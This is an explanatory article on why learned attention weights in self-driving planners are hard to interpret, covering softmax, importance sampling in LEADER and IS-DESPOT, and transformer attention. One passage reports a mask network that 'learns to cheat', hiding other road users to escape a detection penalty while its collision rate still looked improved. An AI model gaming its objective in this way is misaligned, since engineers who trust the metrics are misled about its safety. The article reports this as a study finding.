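# Interpretability limits of neural attention generators in safety-critical planning

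## What is a neural attention generator?

A neural attention generator is a neural network that outputs a set of weights, which a separate planning program uses to decide how a vehicle or robot should move. For example, a self-driving car may be about to change into the left lane when one vehicle is very close to its intended path and another, further from that path, is also changing lanes and will cut in front of the car first. The vehicle cutting in matters more, but a rule that ranks vehicles by distance would put the closer one first. Refaat, Ding and colleagues (2019) report this example from their work at the driverless-car company Waymo in *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation*. A learned model gave the vehicle cutting in the higher score.

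An engineer can read the attention scores afterwards, one per vehicle. Finding out why the network computed those scores is much harder, because the calculation uses a large number of parameters whose values were learned in training rather than chosen by a person.

### From sensors to steering

Most self-driving software works in stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception finds the objects and lanes in that data, and prediction estimates what other road users will do next. Planning then picks a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. The main alternative is an end-to-end system, in which one network maps sensor data straight to driving commands. A designer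 who uses an attention generator usually keeps the planner and adds a network at one point to supply numbers that used to be set by hand.

A planner is a program that compares actions the vehicle could take and selects one. For example, the planner in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) samples many trajectories that the car could physically drive. For each trajectory, it looks up a cost for the car's position at each future moment and adds up these costs. It then selects the trajectory with the lowest total.

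A car's sensors cannot detect much of the information its planner needs, such as where other drivers intend to go. A driver waiting at a junction may intend to go straight, turn left or turn right. The planner assigns each intention a probability, say 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and revises these probabilities as the other vehicle moves. This set of probabilities is called a belief. It measures how likely each intention is, but not how dangerous. The right turn may have a probability of only 0.1 and still be the only route that crosses the car's path, so a planner with time to examine only a few possible futures may never examine it.

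### How scores become weights

Neural networks naturally produce scores of any size, positive or negative. To turn them into weights that behave like probabilities, designers commonly end the network with a function called softmax. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

weight of i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all items

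Suppose a network gives the three neighbours in a lane change the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. (The numbers are invented.)

| Neighbour | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cutting in | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| Vehicle nearest the path | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Vehicle following behind | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 11.21 | 1.00 |

The weights depend only on the differences between scores, which limits what a reader can infer from them. If the score of the following vehicle rises to 2.1, the weight of the vehicle cutting in drops from 0.66 to 0.40, although neither that vehicle nor its score has changed. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves every weight unchanged, so three harmless neighbours and three dangerous ones can produce the same weights. A weight of 0.66 therefore shows that a vehicle scored higher than the others, but not that it is dangerous.

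### Three uses of learned weights

Learned weights can determine which futures a planner samples. The term "attention generator" comes from *LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022), which trained a network with a softmax output to produce an importance distribution. The planner samples other drivers' intentions with these probabilities, which deliberately differ from its belief. For example, the junction driver's right turn might keep its belief probability of 0.1 but get a sampling probability of 0.5. The driving planner in *Vec-QMDP* (2026) also shifts its sampling toward hazardous intentions, but instead of a network, it uses the map layout and predicted crossings with the car's own route to pick out the relevant road users.

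They can also determine which terms of a cost count most. A planner that minimises a cost has to trade off staying on the line against holding speed or steering smoothly, and the best trade-off for a straight works poorly in a corner. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues, 2026), a network resets seven such cost weights as a simulated racing car goes round the track, while the vehicle model and the physical limits stay fixed. Each weight has its own permitted range, and the weights do not sum to one.

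*Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classifies learned sampling distributions and learned cost weights as "learning-augmented classical planning". The learned part guides the classical planner, which produces the final trajectory or command. The survey's main reservation is that the result depends on how good the learned guidance is in situations unlike the training data.

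The remaining use comes earlier in the pipeline and determines which inputs the system processes at all. *Perceive, Attend, and Drive* (Wei, Ren and colleagues, 2020) adds a small second network to a planner of the kind Zeng and colleagues describe, where one large network computes both the detected objects and the costs. The small network takes in a bird's-eye grid of the scene and scores every cell. Each score is then converted to a one or a zero to form the attention mask, and the large network runs its computationally heavy layers only where the mask is one. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the hard step provides no useful gradient for training. During training, the method therefore adds random noise to the scores and computes gradients using a smooth softmax in place of the hard step.

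Nobody labelled the important regions by hand. One part of the training loss penalised the network when a sampled trajectory came out cheaper than the one a human driver had actually taken, or not dearer by enough. Another penalised errors in detecting and forecasting other road users, mostly those inside the mask, and a further charge for every cell left switched on kept the mask small. The researchers then compared the learned mask with simple fixed ones on their own driving data:

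| Mask | Cells skipped | Computation (billion operations) | Planned trajectories that collide within 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 22.73 | 0.639% |
| Detected vehicles only | 93.6% | 5.43 | 0.639% |
| Circle around the car | 94.0% | 5.31 | 0.584% |
| Whole road surface | 68.9% | 12.85 | 0.548% |
| Learned | 95.0% | 5.22 | 0.511% |

The saving in computation is large and hard to dispute, but the safety gain is less convincing. The drop from 0.639% to 0.511% amounts to about six of the 5,000 validation frames, and a plain circle around the car achieves nearly half of it. The test also replayed recorded traffic, so the other vehicles did not react to the car. The improvement was more convincing on the public nuScenes dataset, from 2.198% to 1.588%, compared with 2.073% for the circle.

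Wei and colleagues also say that viewing the mask makes the system more interpretable, and they show masks for four scenes in support. One of their training runs is a better argument for viewing it. When detection errors counted only inside the mask, the network, in their words, "learns to cheat". Its mask avoided all the other road users, which removed the penalty for misjudging them. That network's collision rate was 0.548%, still lower than with no mask, so an engineer who saw only the collision figures would have taken it for an improvement. They fixed the problem by counting errors everywhere, at a low weight.

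A picture of the mask can still mislead, because a pedestrian in an area the mask sets to zero may well have influenced the plan. Each masked stage of the large network computes x + F(x ⊙ A), where x is the incoming data, A the mask, F the compute-heavy layers and ⊙ cell-by-cell multiplication. Where A is zero, F receives nothing from that cell, but x itself still passes through unchanged. The detection results fit this. With 95% of cells masked, the score for finding objects anywhere in the scene fell only from 97.8 to 96.3 out of 100 when a rough location was enough, though it fell from 80.3 to 74.9 when the location had to be precise.

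The mask also fits the definition of an attention generator more loosely than the sampling and cost weights do, because it acts on the computation that supplies the planner's costs, not on the choice among trajectories. Masking has carried over to newer driving models that process images as tokens, which are small patches handled as units. *VLDrive* (2025), for instance, learns which visual tokens to keep and is penalised in training if it cannot reconstruct the discarded ones from the rest.

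### Internal attention weights

"Attention weights" is also the standard name for a different set of numbers inside a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models and many driving models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, and in each layer every token gathers information from the others in proportion to these internal attention weights. *SpecPrune-VLA* (2025), a paper on models that control robots, indexes each weight by its layer, its head (one of several parallel sets of weights within a layer), the token that gathers and the token it gathers from. In a typical use, the driverless-car company Motional's learned planner uses these weights to relate road users to one another and to the car (Hu, 2025, in the company's engineering post *Technical Speaking*).

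The image-processing part of one compact driving model, described in *Structured Labeling Enables Faster Vision-Language Models for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), has 24 layers with 16 heads each. It therefore produces 384 tables of attention weights for a single image, each with an entry for every pair of tokens. No planner receives these weights, and later layers mix and transform the information they pass along. By contrast, a generated weight of 0.66 enters the planner at a specific line of its code.

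Softmax commonly produces both internal attention weights and masks, so the difference lies in how people use the numbers. *SpecPrune-VLA* averages internal attention weights into a relevance score for each image token and discards the tokens that score low, which in effect uses the weights as a mask. *Importance is in your attention* (2022) extracts importance scores for surrounding vehicles from a prediction model's internal attention and checks them against the trajectory the same model predicts for the car, but leaves the connection to a real planner for later work.

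### What a weight does and why it is there

An engineer can test how a generated weight affects the plan by changing it from 0.66 to 0.30, rerunning the planner with everything else held fixed, and comparing the two trajectories. This test does not show why the network produced 0.66. The network may have responded to the other vehicle's speed, its position, or some feature of the road that happened to accompany dangerous vehicles in the training data. Any of these would produce the same weight on the road where the engineer tests it.

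Descriptions of these systems often conflate the effect of a weight with its origin. Shen and colleagues credit learning-augmented planners with maintaining the interpretability of classical ones, which is fair for a weight's effect but not for its origin. An engineer can trace both with the rules in *Vec-QMDP*, because they single out a vehicle based on a predicted crossing that anyone can check on the map. Zarrouki and colleagues plot their seven weights around a lap and correlate them with speed and curvature, but they note that the correlations show "associations, not causality".

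An explanation of where a model's output came from can be plausible or faithful, and the two qualities are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the standard definitions. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Either can occur without the other. If a display highlights the vehicle cutting in when the network responded to the lane markings beside it, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and it will keep looking right until the markings change. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case where much depends on the explanation, as when a judge relies on a program's account of why a defendant is likely to reoffend. Faithfulness is also harder to measure. Researchers can ask people whether an explanation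 is convincing, but they can't directly observe the model's decision process. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, they therefore have to assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

Designers accept a component they cannot fully explain mainly because the readable alternatives perform worse. In Waymo's ranking test, the learned model put one of the most relevant road users first 86.88% of the time, compared with 21.89% for hand-written rules. A pair of learned decision trees using only hand-designed measurements, such as distance and speed, reached 77.97%, so the neural network itself accounts for about nine percentage points. Whether this trade-off is acceptable is partly a matter for certification, in which an authority examines a design and the evidence for its safety before approving it for a stated use.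 Certification of learned components is most developed in aviation.

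## How do learned weights change a planner's decision?

LEADER, which Danesh and colleagues built for driving in crowded city traffic, introduced the idea of training a neural network to choose which futures a planner samples. At each step of the drive, LEADER first updates its belief about where nearby road users intend to go. The attention generator then computes an importance distribution from that belief and the latest observation of the scene. The planner samples futures from this distribution, compares the car's options across them, corrects for the altered sampling and carries out the best first action.

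The network affects the car only through the choice of samples, and how much that choice matters depends on how the planner uses them.

### Planning when intentions are hidden

LEADER's planner treats driving as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical model for making decisions without seeing everything that matters. A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the available actions and the observations the sensors might return. It also gives the probability of each next state and each observation, and a reward for every action in every state, with a large negative reward for a collision. The planner looks for the course of action with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than immediate ones.

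*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) describes IS-DESPOT, the planner that LEADER builds on, and a POMDP for a small self-driving vehicle on a university plaza. The state contains the vehicle's position, orientation and speed, and each pedestrian's position, speed and goal. The planner observes the vehicle's position and speed and the pedestrians' positions, and has to infer their goals from how they move. The vehicle can accelerate, keep its speed or slow down.

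The belief about a hidden goal changes by Bayes' rule. The new probability of an intention is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how likely that intention made the latest observation. Suppose the junction driver, whose probabilities were 0.6 for going straight, 0.3 for turning left and 0.1 for turning right, now slows down. If drivers slow like this 20% of the time when going straight and 60% of the time when turning either way, the products are 0.12, 0.18 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17.

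The planner chooses an action by searching a belief tree whose root is the current belief. The tree branches on every action the car could take, then on every observation that might follow, and each new node holds the belief the car would then have. The planner calculates values from the ends of the branches back to the root, taking the highest value among actions and the probability-weighted average over observations. The resulting plan can include waiting for information, such as slowing down now and accelerating only if the pedestrian turns away.

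The full tree is far too large to search while driving. With |A| actions, |Z| possible observations and a depth of D steps, it has on the order of |A|^D × |Z|^D nodes. Three actions, ten observations and five steps give about 24 million nodes. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) reduces the tree by sampling K scenarios in advance. Each scenario fixes a starting state, including hidden intentions, and a sequence of random numbers that determines the outcome of every later chance event. The tree keeps all the actions but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. This leaves on the order of |A|^D × K nodes, or about 24,000 with 100 scenarios.

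The planner picks the plan that scores best on its K scenarios, but that plan may score best only because none of those scenarios contained the event that would have ruined it. Ye and colleagues call this overfitting and subtract a penalty from a plan's score that grows with the plan's size. The penalty discourages elaborate plans based on a few samples, but it can't account for a danger that no scenario contains.

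### Rare dangers and small samples

Luo and colleagues staged such a case on the plaza. A pedestrian walked towards a shop for several steps and then turned abruptly towards a garage, across the vehicle's route. Before he turned, the belief had come to assign a very low probability to the garage. The planner that sampled from the belief therefore drew almost no futures in which he went there, and it accelerated. When he turned, the vehicle was moving too fast to slow in time and made an emergency stop. In a nearly identical scene, a planner that sampled the garage more often kept its speed steady, slowed twice when he turned, and let him pass.

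That was one acted scene, and the researchers had set the importance distribution by hand. Their simulations are better evidence. They ran 15,000 trials with each planner because collisions were too rare to measure with fewer. The collision rate with importance sampling was nearly four times lower. Travel time and total acceleration were comparable, so the vehicle did not avoid collisions just by driving slowly.

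Some planners are designed to ignore unlikely futures. In *Learning Online Belief Prediction for Efficient POMDP Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a network supplies the belief as six predicted trajectories per road user, each with a probability, and the planner's collision cost ignores any trajectory with a probability below 0.15. In simulations of 200 recorded traffic scenes, this cut-off left the success rate at 0.98 and raised the average reward from 44.85 to 46.62, partly because the car drove more like the recorded human. These figures show no harm from ignoring unlikely futures, but an event that happens in one scene out of a hundred would appear only about twice in such a test.

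A network of this kind also affects the decision more directly than an attention generator does. If the network gives a cut-in too low a probability, the planner's estimate of the risk is too low. LEADER's generator can give the same cut-in a poor sampling weight without changing the belief, which the planner uses to correct its estimate.

### A cut-in with a probability of 0.01

Suppose the vehicle in the next lane will cut in with probability 0.01. If the car keeps its speed, a cut-in costs 100 and anything else costs nothing, so the expected cost of keeping speed is 1. Slowing down costs 0.5 whatever happens. Slowing is the better choice. (The numbers are invented.)

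A planner that draws 100 samples from the belief has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of drawing no cut-in. When that happens, it estimates the cost of keeping speed as zero and keeps its speed.

Importance sampling draws the cut-in more often and gives each sample less weight in the average. Each sampled cost is multiplied by its importance ratio:

estimated cost = (1/K) × sum over the K samples of (belief probability / sampling probability) × cost

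If the generator sets the sampling probability of a cut-in to 0.5, the ratio is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for a cut-in and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for no cut-in. About 50 of the 100 samples will contain a cut-in, and each adds 100 × 0.02 = 2 to the sum. The estimate is about 50 × 2 / 100 = 1, which is correct. Its standard deviation is 0.1, compared with 1.0 when sampling from the belief. A planner sampling from the belief would need about 9,900 samples to be as accurate.

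Suppose a faulty generator gives the cut-in a sampling probability of only 0.001. The planner then misses it 90% of the time. When the planner draws exactly one cut-in, its ratio is 0.01/0.001 = 10, and the estimated cost rises to 10.

| Sampling probability of the cut-in | Ratio if it cuts in | Ratio if it does not | Chance of missing it | Usual estimate (correct value 1) | Planner slows down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
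| 0.01 (the belief) | 1 | 1 | 37% | 0, 1 or 2 | 63% of the time |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.98 | practically zero | 0.8 to 1.2 | practically always |
| 0.001 (faulty) | 10 | 0.99 | 90% | 0, occasionally 10 | 10% of the time |

All three estimates are correct on average. The planner draws an intention with its sampling probability and then divides by that probability, so the two cancel and leave the average under the belief. This works for any weights, provided every intention that matters has some chance of being drawn. A softmax formally meets that condition because its outputs are always above zero. The faulty generator therefore passes a test of whether the planner's estimates are right on average, but it still causes the wrong decision nine times out of ten because a car makes each decision once, from a single set of samples.

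Notes from the University of Cambridge describe the same pattern in ordinary random sampling of a quantity with sharp spikes. Most sets of samples give an estimate that is too low, and a few give one that is far too high. The planner can't determine from its samples which error it has made.

The effective sample size, the usual check on importance sampling, also fails here. It is the square of the sum of the ratios divided by the sum of their squares, and it estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative. With a sampling probability of 0.5, the 100 samples are worth about 51. With the faulty generator, no cut-in appears in 90% of cases, and the effective sample size is then 100, the maximum, because all the ratios are equal. It falls to about 59 when one cut-in does appear, so the check gives a worse result when the planner has found the danger than when it has missed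 it.

### What good weights look like

Owen (2018) explains in *Monte Carlo* that when a cost is never negative, the best sampling probability is proportional to the belief probability multiplied by the cost. Nobody can use this rule exactly, because it requires knowing all the costs, which would make sampling unnecessary. A generator should instead approximate it with weights that combine how likely an intention is with how much it would matter.

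Luo and colleagues derive a version for planners, where the outcome of a given starting state is itself uncertain:

sampling probability of s ∝ belief(s) × √(mean(s)² + variance(s))

Here the mean and variance are those of the total reward an agent, such as the car, receives when it starts from state s and follows a given plan. In a test of the rule, a tiger waits behind the right-hand door with probability 0.01, and opening that door when the tiger is there gives a reward of −10,000. In simulation, the total reward had a mean of 4.36 and a variance of 7.34 with the tiger on the left, and a mean of −65.84 and a variance of about 567,000 with the tiger on the right. The square roots of the squared mean plus the variance are about 5.1 and 756. Multiplying these by the state probabilities, 0.99 and 0.01, gives 5.1 and 7.6, so the rare state gets 60% of the samples.

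With those weights, the planner was close to optimal using 32 scenarios, while the planner that sampled from the belief had not reached that level with 500. The advantage disappeared in tasks without rare events that carry large penalties. In the original puzzle, for example, where the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, the best importance distribution is the same as the belief.

Before LEADER, the researchers had already learned the weights in a planner's importance distribution from data. They ran the ordinary planner 50,000 times offline for each task, sorted the states it visited into bins by a few hand-chosen features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and recorded the mean and variance of the reward in each bin. An engineer who wants to know why a state has a high weight can look up the mean and variance for its bin. However, someone must choose the features,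 and the method needs a great deal of data. For the vehicle on the plaza, the researchers could not collect enough driving data, so they set the distribution by hand.

LEADER uses a network to compute the weights from the live scene. This removes the need for hand-chosen bins, but it also leaves engineers without a table to consult.

### Twenty neighbours at once

A sampled future in city traffic contains an intention for every nearby road user. If the planner samples these intentions independently, the ratio for the whole future is the product of the individual ratios. *BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses this product over all road users when its planner picks the final trajectory.

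The ratio is a product over neighbours, so it can grow quickly as neighbours are added. Suppose the car has 20 independent neighbours, each with a 0.01 chance of cutting in, and the generator samples each cut-in with probability 0.5. The most likely future by far is that nobody cuts in, with a belief probability of 0.99^20, or 82%. The planner draws that future with probability 0.5^20, or about once in a million samples. The ratio of the belief probability to the sampling probability is therefore 1.98^20, which is more than 850,000.

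A planner that draws 100 samples per decision will sample the ordinary case in only about one decision in 10,000. Its typical sample has ten vehicles cutting in at once and a ratio of about 0.00000000000001, so the estimated cost of every action is close to zero, apart from costs the planner adds without sampling. The estimate is correct on average only because of rare samples with very few cut-ins. Dividing by the sum of the ratios, as many planners do, keeps the estimate from collapsing to zero, but the result then depends on whichever sample has the fewest cut-ins. That sample usually has four or five, although four or more cut-ins have a probability of about 0.004% under the belief.

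Each weight in this example is reasonable on its own, and a sampling probability of 0.5 was nearly ideal with one neighbour. The problem comes from raising all 20 sampling probabilities to 0.5 at once. A smaller increase is harmless, since sampling each cut-in with probability 0.05 gives the ordinary case a ratio of only 2.3.

Owen ran into the same problem when estimating the probability that a software project with ten tasks, which takes about 18 days on average, would take more than 70. Direct simulation produced such a delay only twice in 10,000 tries. He then made all ten tasks four times longer on average and corrected for the change with the ratios, but his 10,000 samples had an effective sample size of only 4.9, and a single sample carried 43% of the total weight. When he instead lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date and drew 200,000 samples, the effective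 sample size was about 7,470, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with direct simulation.

The same repair would work in traffic. If the planner changed the sampling for only two risky neighbours out of the 20 and sampled the others from the belief, the others' ratios would be 1, and the largest ratio in the example would fall from over 850,000 to 3.9. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) showed another remedy, which caps the ratios by mixing some of the belief into the importance distribution.

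Ratios also multiply over time if the planner alters the sampling at every step. Luo and colleagues proved that IS-DESPOT finds a near-optimal plan with high probability, but their guarantee weakens as the largest possible ratio grows. The main error term is proportional to that ratio divided by the number of scenarios, and the ratio equals the largest single-step ratio raised to the power of the search depth. A ratio of 1.98 at each of ten steps gives 926, so the planner would need roughly 926 times as many scenarios to keep the same guarantee as with a ratio of 1. The guarantee covers any reasonable importance distribution, including one from a neural network, but its strength depends on how extreme the network's weights are.

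### Training the generator against the planner

Nobody can label the correct weight for another road user's left turn, so Danesh and colleagues trained the generator without labels. The planner chooses actions to maximize its estimated value, while the generator chooses an importance distribution to minimize that estimate. This training is meant to teach the generator to pick out the most adversarial behaviour, meaning whatever would hurt the current plan most, and the planner to cope with it.

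Training the generator requires an estimate of how a small change in the weights it produces would change the planner's value estimate. A tree search built from random samples doesn't provide this in a form a network can learn from, so LEADER trains another network, called a critic, to predict the planner's value estimate from the belief, the observation and the weights. Because the critic is smooth, the training procedure can use its gradients to adjust the generator to lower the predicted value. Meanwhile, the planner keeps driving in simulation with the generator's current weights, which provides new examples for the critic.

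For any fixed plan, the corrected estimate has the same average whatever the weights are, as the cut-in example showed. With unlimited samples, the planner would reach the same estimate and choose the same plan under every importance distribution, so no distribution would give the generator an advantage. Whatever the generator learns must therefore depend on the planner having few samples.

The cut-in example shows how that can work. The planner takes the cheaper of two options, keeping its speed at an estimated cost or slowing down at a cost of 0.5. When it misses the cut-in, it expects to pay nothing. Its expectations are therefore too rosy on average, and the fewer cut-ins it sees, the rosier they are:

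| Sampling probability of the cut-in | Cost the planner expects, on average | Cost of its choices, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A generator trained to make the planner's estimates as pessimistic as possible will move down this table, towards weights that also lead to better decisions. In a simple case like this one, the most it can do is remove the planner's optimism, because choosing the lowest of several noisy cost estimates makes the planner too optimistic on average, never too pessimistic. This is a good argument for LEADER's training method, and it explains how adversarial training on a quantity that the weights cannot change on average still teaches the network something useful.

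### What the weights mean

For the same reason, the weights are hard to interpret. In the example, sampling probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 all give the planner an expected cost of almost exactly 0.50, so training does practically nothing to favor one over the others, and a trained generator could end up with any of the three. Someone who found weights of 0.3 and 0.9 for the same vehicle in two such generators might wrongly conclude that the difference reflected how dangerous each generator rated the vehicle.

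A weight also depends on the decision the car faces. If slowing down had no drawback, the planner would slow down whatever intentions it sampled, and the generator could give the cut-in any weight without affecting the result, even though the cut-in would be just as dangerous. A low weight can therefore mean that an intention is harmless, or that it is dangerous but the car will avoid it anyway.

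The learned weights also depend on the number of samples. With 10,000 samples drawn directly from the belief, the planner in the example would hardly ever miss the cut-in, so training would barely raise the cut-in's weight. A faster computer allows more samples, so retraining the generator after installing one could change its weights in a scene where the traffic and the danger were the same.

In practice, the generator responds to the critic's prediction of the planner's estimate, not to the estimate itself. If the critic wrongly predicts that buses will ruin plans, the generator will learn to give weight to buses. The importance ratios will still keep the planner's estimates right on average, so the only sign of the error may be that the planner samples in the wrong place.

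The weights in Luo and colleagues' binned method are easier to interpret than LEADER's, because a formula ties each one to a probability, a mean and a variance. LEADER learns its weights by training a generator against a critic, so they reflect whatever had lowered the critic's prediction by the time training stopped. Danger is probably a large part of this, but the training objective gives no way to separate it from other factors.

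### LEADER's results

Danesh and colleagues trained LEADER in SUMMIT, a simulator of dense urban traffic, using the street layouts of Meskel Square in Addis Ababa, the Magic Roundabout in Swindon and a highway in Singapore. They then compared it across 400 test runs with planners that used simpler importance distributions. One gave every intention the same weight. Another set the weights by time to collision, a common measure of urgency based on how soon two road users would hit each other if they kept the same speed and direction.

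Learned weights halved LEADER's collision rate, from 0.014 per 1,000 time steps with uniform weights to 0.007. Time-to-collision weights, which most engineers would have chosen, did no better than uniform weights, at 0.016. This suggests that urgency alone is a poor guide to which futures a planner needs to examine, which supports learning the weights.

It is less clear how reliable the halving is. At 0.007 collisions per 1,000 steps, a car collides about once in 143,000 steps. For LEADER's figure to be based on even ten collisions, each of 400 runs would have had to last about 3,600 steps. Unless the runs were very long, the comparison is based on a few crashes, and a few more or fewer would substantially change the ratio between the planners. Luo and colleagues ran 15,000 trials per planner, which gives an idea of how many it takes to measure rare collisions well.

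The simulation was also easier for the planner than real driving would be, because the same model of road users' movement, GAMMA, both drove the simulated traffic and predicted it for the planner. On a real street, the predictions would sometimes be wrong in ways the planner could not represent. The ratios correct for sampling an intention too often or too rarely, but not for a driver who does something outside the list of intentions, because that behaviour has no belief probability. Luo and colleagues name the need for a realistic simulator as a limitation of their learned distributions, and a generator trained by driving in simulation has the same limitation.

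These results give reasonable but limited evidence that the learned weights have a good effect, and much less evidence about why the generator produced them. Danesh and colleagues examined the weights by visualising them in three selected scenes, one from each location. Each picture highlights one road user and colours its possible routes from low weight to high. For every other road user, it shows only the route with the highest weight.

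A viewer can check whether the highlighted routes look threatening, which tests plausibility. The pictures do not show what the generator would have done if the road user had been slower, further away, or a bus. They also do not show whether the planner would have driven differently with other weights. Researchers could test both in the simulator.

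## Why is it hard to tell what a weight responds to?

Several properties of neural networks and their training make it hard to tell which features of a scene determine a generator's weights. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in networks that output a trajectory or driving commands directly. Engineers build and train attention generators in much the same way, so the same difficulties apply.

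### Mixing across layers

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) introduces one of the easier driving networks to inspect, a planner for the driving simulator CARLA. The planner is a transformer that receives a list of objects instead of camera images. Each nearby vehicle, pedestrian or traffic cone is one token, which holds the object's type, position, heading and size. Other tokens hold a map of the road, the speed limit and 20 points along the route. The network outputs eight future positions a quarter of a second apart, which set the car's speed, and 20 points a metre apart, which set its steering.

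Even this planner has 41.4 million parameters, in eight layers of eight heads each (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026, *Attention Is Not Relevance*). After the first layer, a vehicle's token also holds information from other tokens, so a weight on that token is no longer just a weight on that vehicle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last layer gives a van's token a weight of 0.7 and a bus's token 0.3, but the van's token took 60% of its content from the bus in the layer before. If the bus's token kept only its own content, the bus supplied 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.72 of the result and the van 0.28, even though the last layer's weights suggest that the van contributed more.

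*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measured this mixing in a language model. In the first three layers, the word at each position always contributed most to its own token. In the last two layers, another word contributed more in 30% of cases, although the token's original word was often still recoverable.

Researchers can combine internal attention weights into one score per object in several ways, which can produce different results. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared three on PlanT 2.0. The first uses only the last layer. The second adds the weights from every layer and head, so a vehicle can score highly even if only a few heads weighted it strongly. The third multiplies the weights layer by layer, as in the bus example, and gives higher scores to vehicles that receive high weights throughout.

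Different weights can also produce the same output. A head multiplies each token's content by its weight and adds up the results. If three tokens hold the numbers 1, 2 and 3, then weights of 0, 1 and 0 give a total of 2, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. This can happen whenever there are more tokens than numbers in each token's content. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the way a real network generates its weights limits which patterns it can produce, so many of the alternatives may never arise. This is a good objection, but it makes the ambiguity depend on the network's dimensions, which a picture of the weights doesn't show.

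Some of a network's response has nothing to do with the scene. PlanT 2.0's plan changed when Lusvarghi and Gozalvez listed the same objects in a different order. The planned speed changed by more than 2 metres per second in 1% of cases, and the planned path moved by more than 1.5 metres on average in the same proportion of cases.

### Memory

A recurrent network, such as LEADER's generator, keeps a memory that it updates at every step from the old memory and the new input. The attention weights it produces can therefore differ between two moments when the traffic looks identical. Suppose each update keeps 80% of the old memory. Ten steps after a vehicle brakes sharply, 11% of the braking's original effect on the memory remains (0.8^10), though the vehicle may be driving normally again. An engineer who varies only the current scene will not find that cause, and there are far more histories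 to test than scenes.

Memory also complicates testing a planner. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited SparseDrive, a public camera-based planner, by deleting detected road users one at a time. They cleared the planner's memory before each frame to keep the frames independent. This makes the test repeatable, but on the road the planner's memory is empty only at the start of a drive.

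Leaving memory out also causes problems. The planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) uses only information from the current moment, and in one ambiguous scene its planned trajectories cut a turn so tightly that the car might have driven the wrong way.

### Weights that must sum to one

A softmax weight can fall because another object's score rises, as in the lane-change example. It also falls whenever a new object appears. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within a fixed range, every weight must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of objects n grows. For example, take a dangerous vehicle with a score of 2 among others that all score 0:

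| Other objects | Weight of the dangerous vehicle |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 19 | 0.28 |
| 99 | 0.07 |

A drop in a vehicle's attention weight from 0.79 to 0.28 might mean that the network now rates the vehicle as less dangerous, or only that the car has reached a busier street.

Softmax weights must sum to one, so they can't all be low even when nothing deserves attention, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out. If the only two objects in view are harmless parked cars, one of them must get a weight of at least 0.5. Transformers often put the surplus on an unimportant token, called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer softmax network needs a sink for a task where it should output nothing until a trigger appears. A network whose attention weights don't have to sum to one can solve the same task without a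 sink.

That remedy is not open to a generator like LEADER's, because sampling probabilities have to sum to one.

### Training for useful weights

As with LEADER's sampling weights, many different patterns of internal attention can do about equally well in training. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) compared three driving agents that had the same architecture and training data but different rewards. All three were trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to collect more reward from the actions it tries in simulation. The basic agent was only penalised for colliding, leaving the road or running red lights. The minimal agent was also rewarded for following the route and making progress. The complete agent's reward added terms for comfort, the speed limit and time to collision.

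Each agent takes in 280 tokens that describe the car, other road users, the road, traffic lights and the route. The researchers averaged the internal attention weights in the first layer that reads these tokens, then added them up by category:

| Agent | Accuracy | Attention to the route | Attention to the road's geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.73% | 7.1% | 63.2% |
| Minimal | 97.26% | 33.5% | 42.7% |
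| Complete | 97.44% | 16.4% | 52.1% |

The agents drove almost equally well by this measure, but their attention to the route varied by a factor of nearly five. We therefore cannot infer where a network's attention goes from the fact that it drives well.

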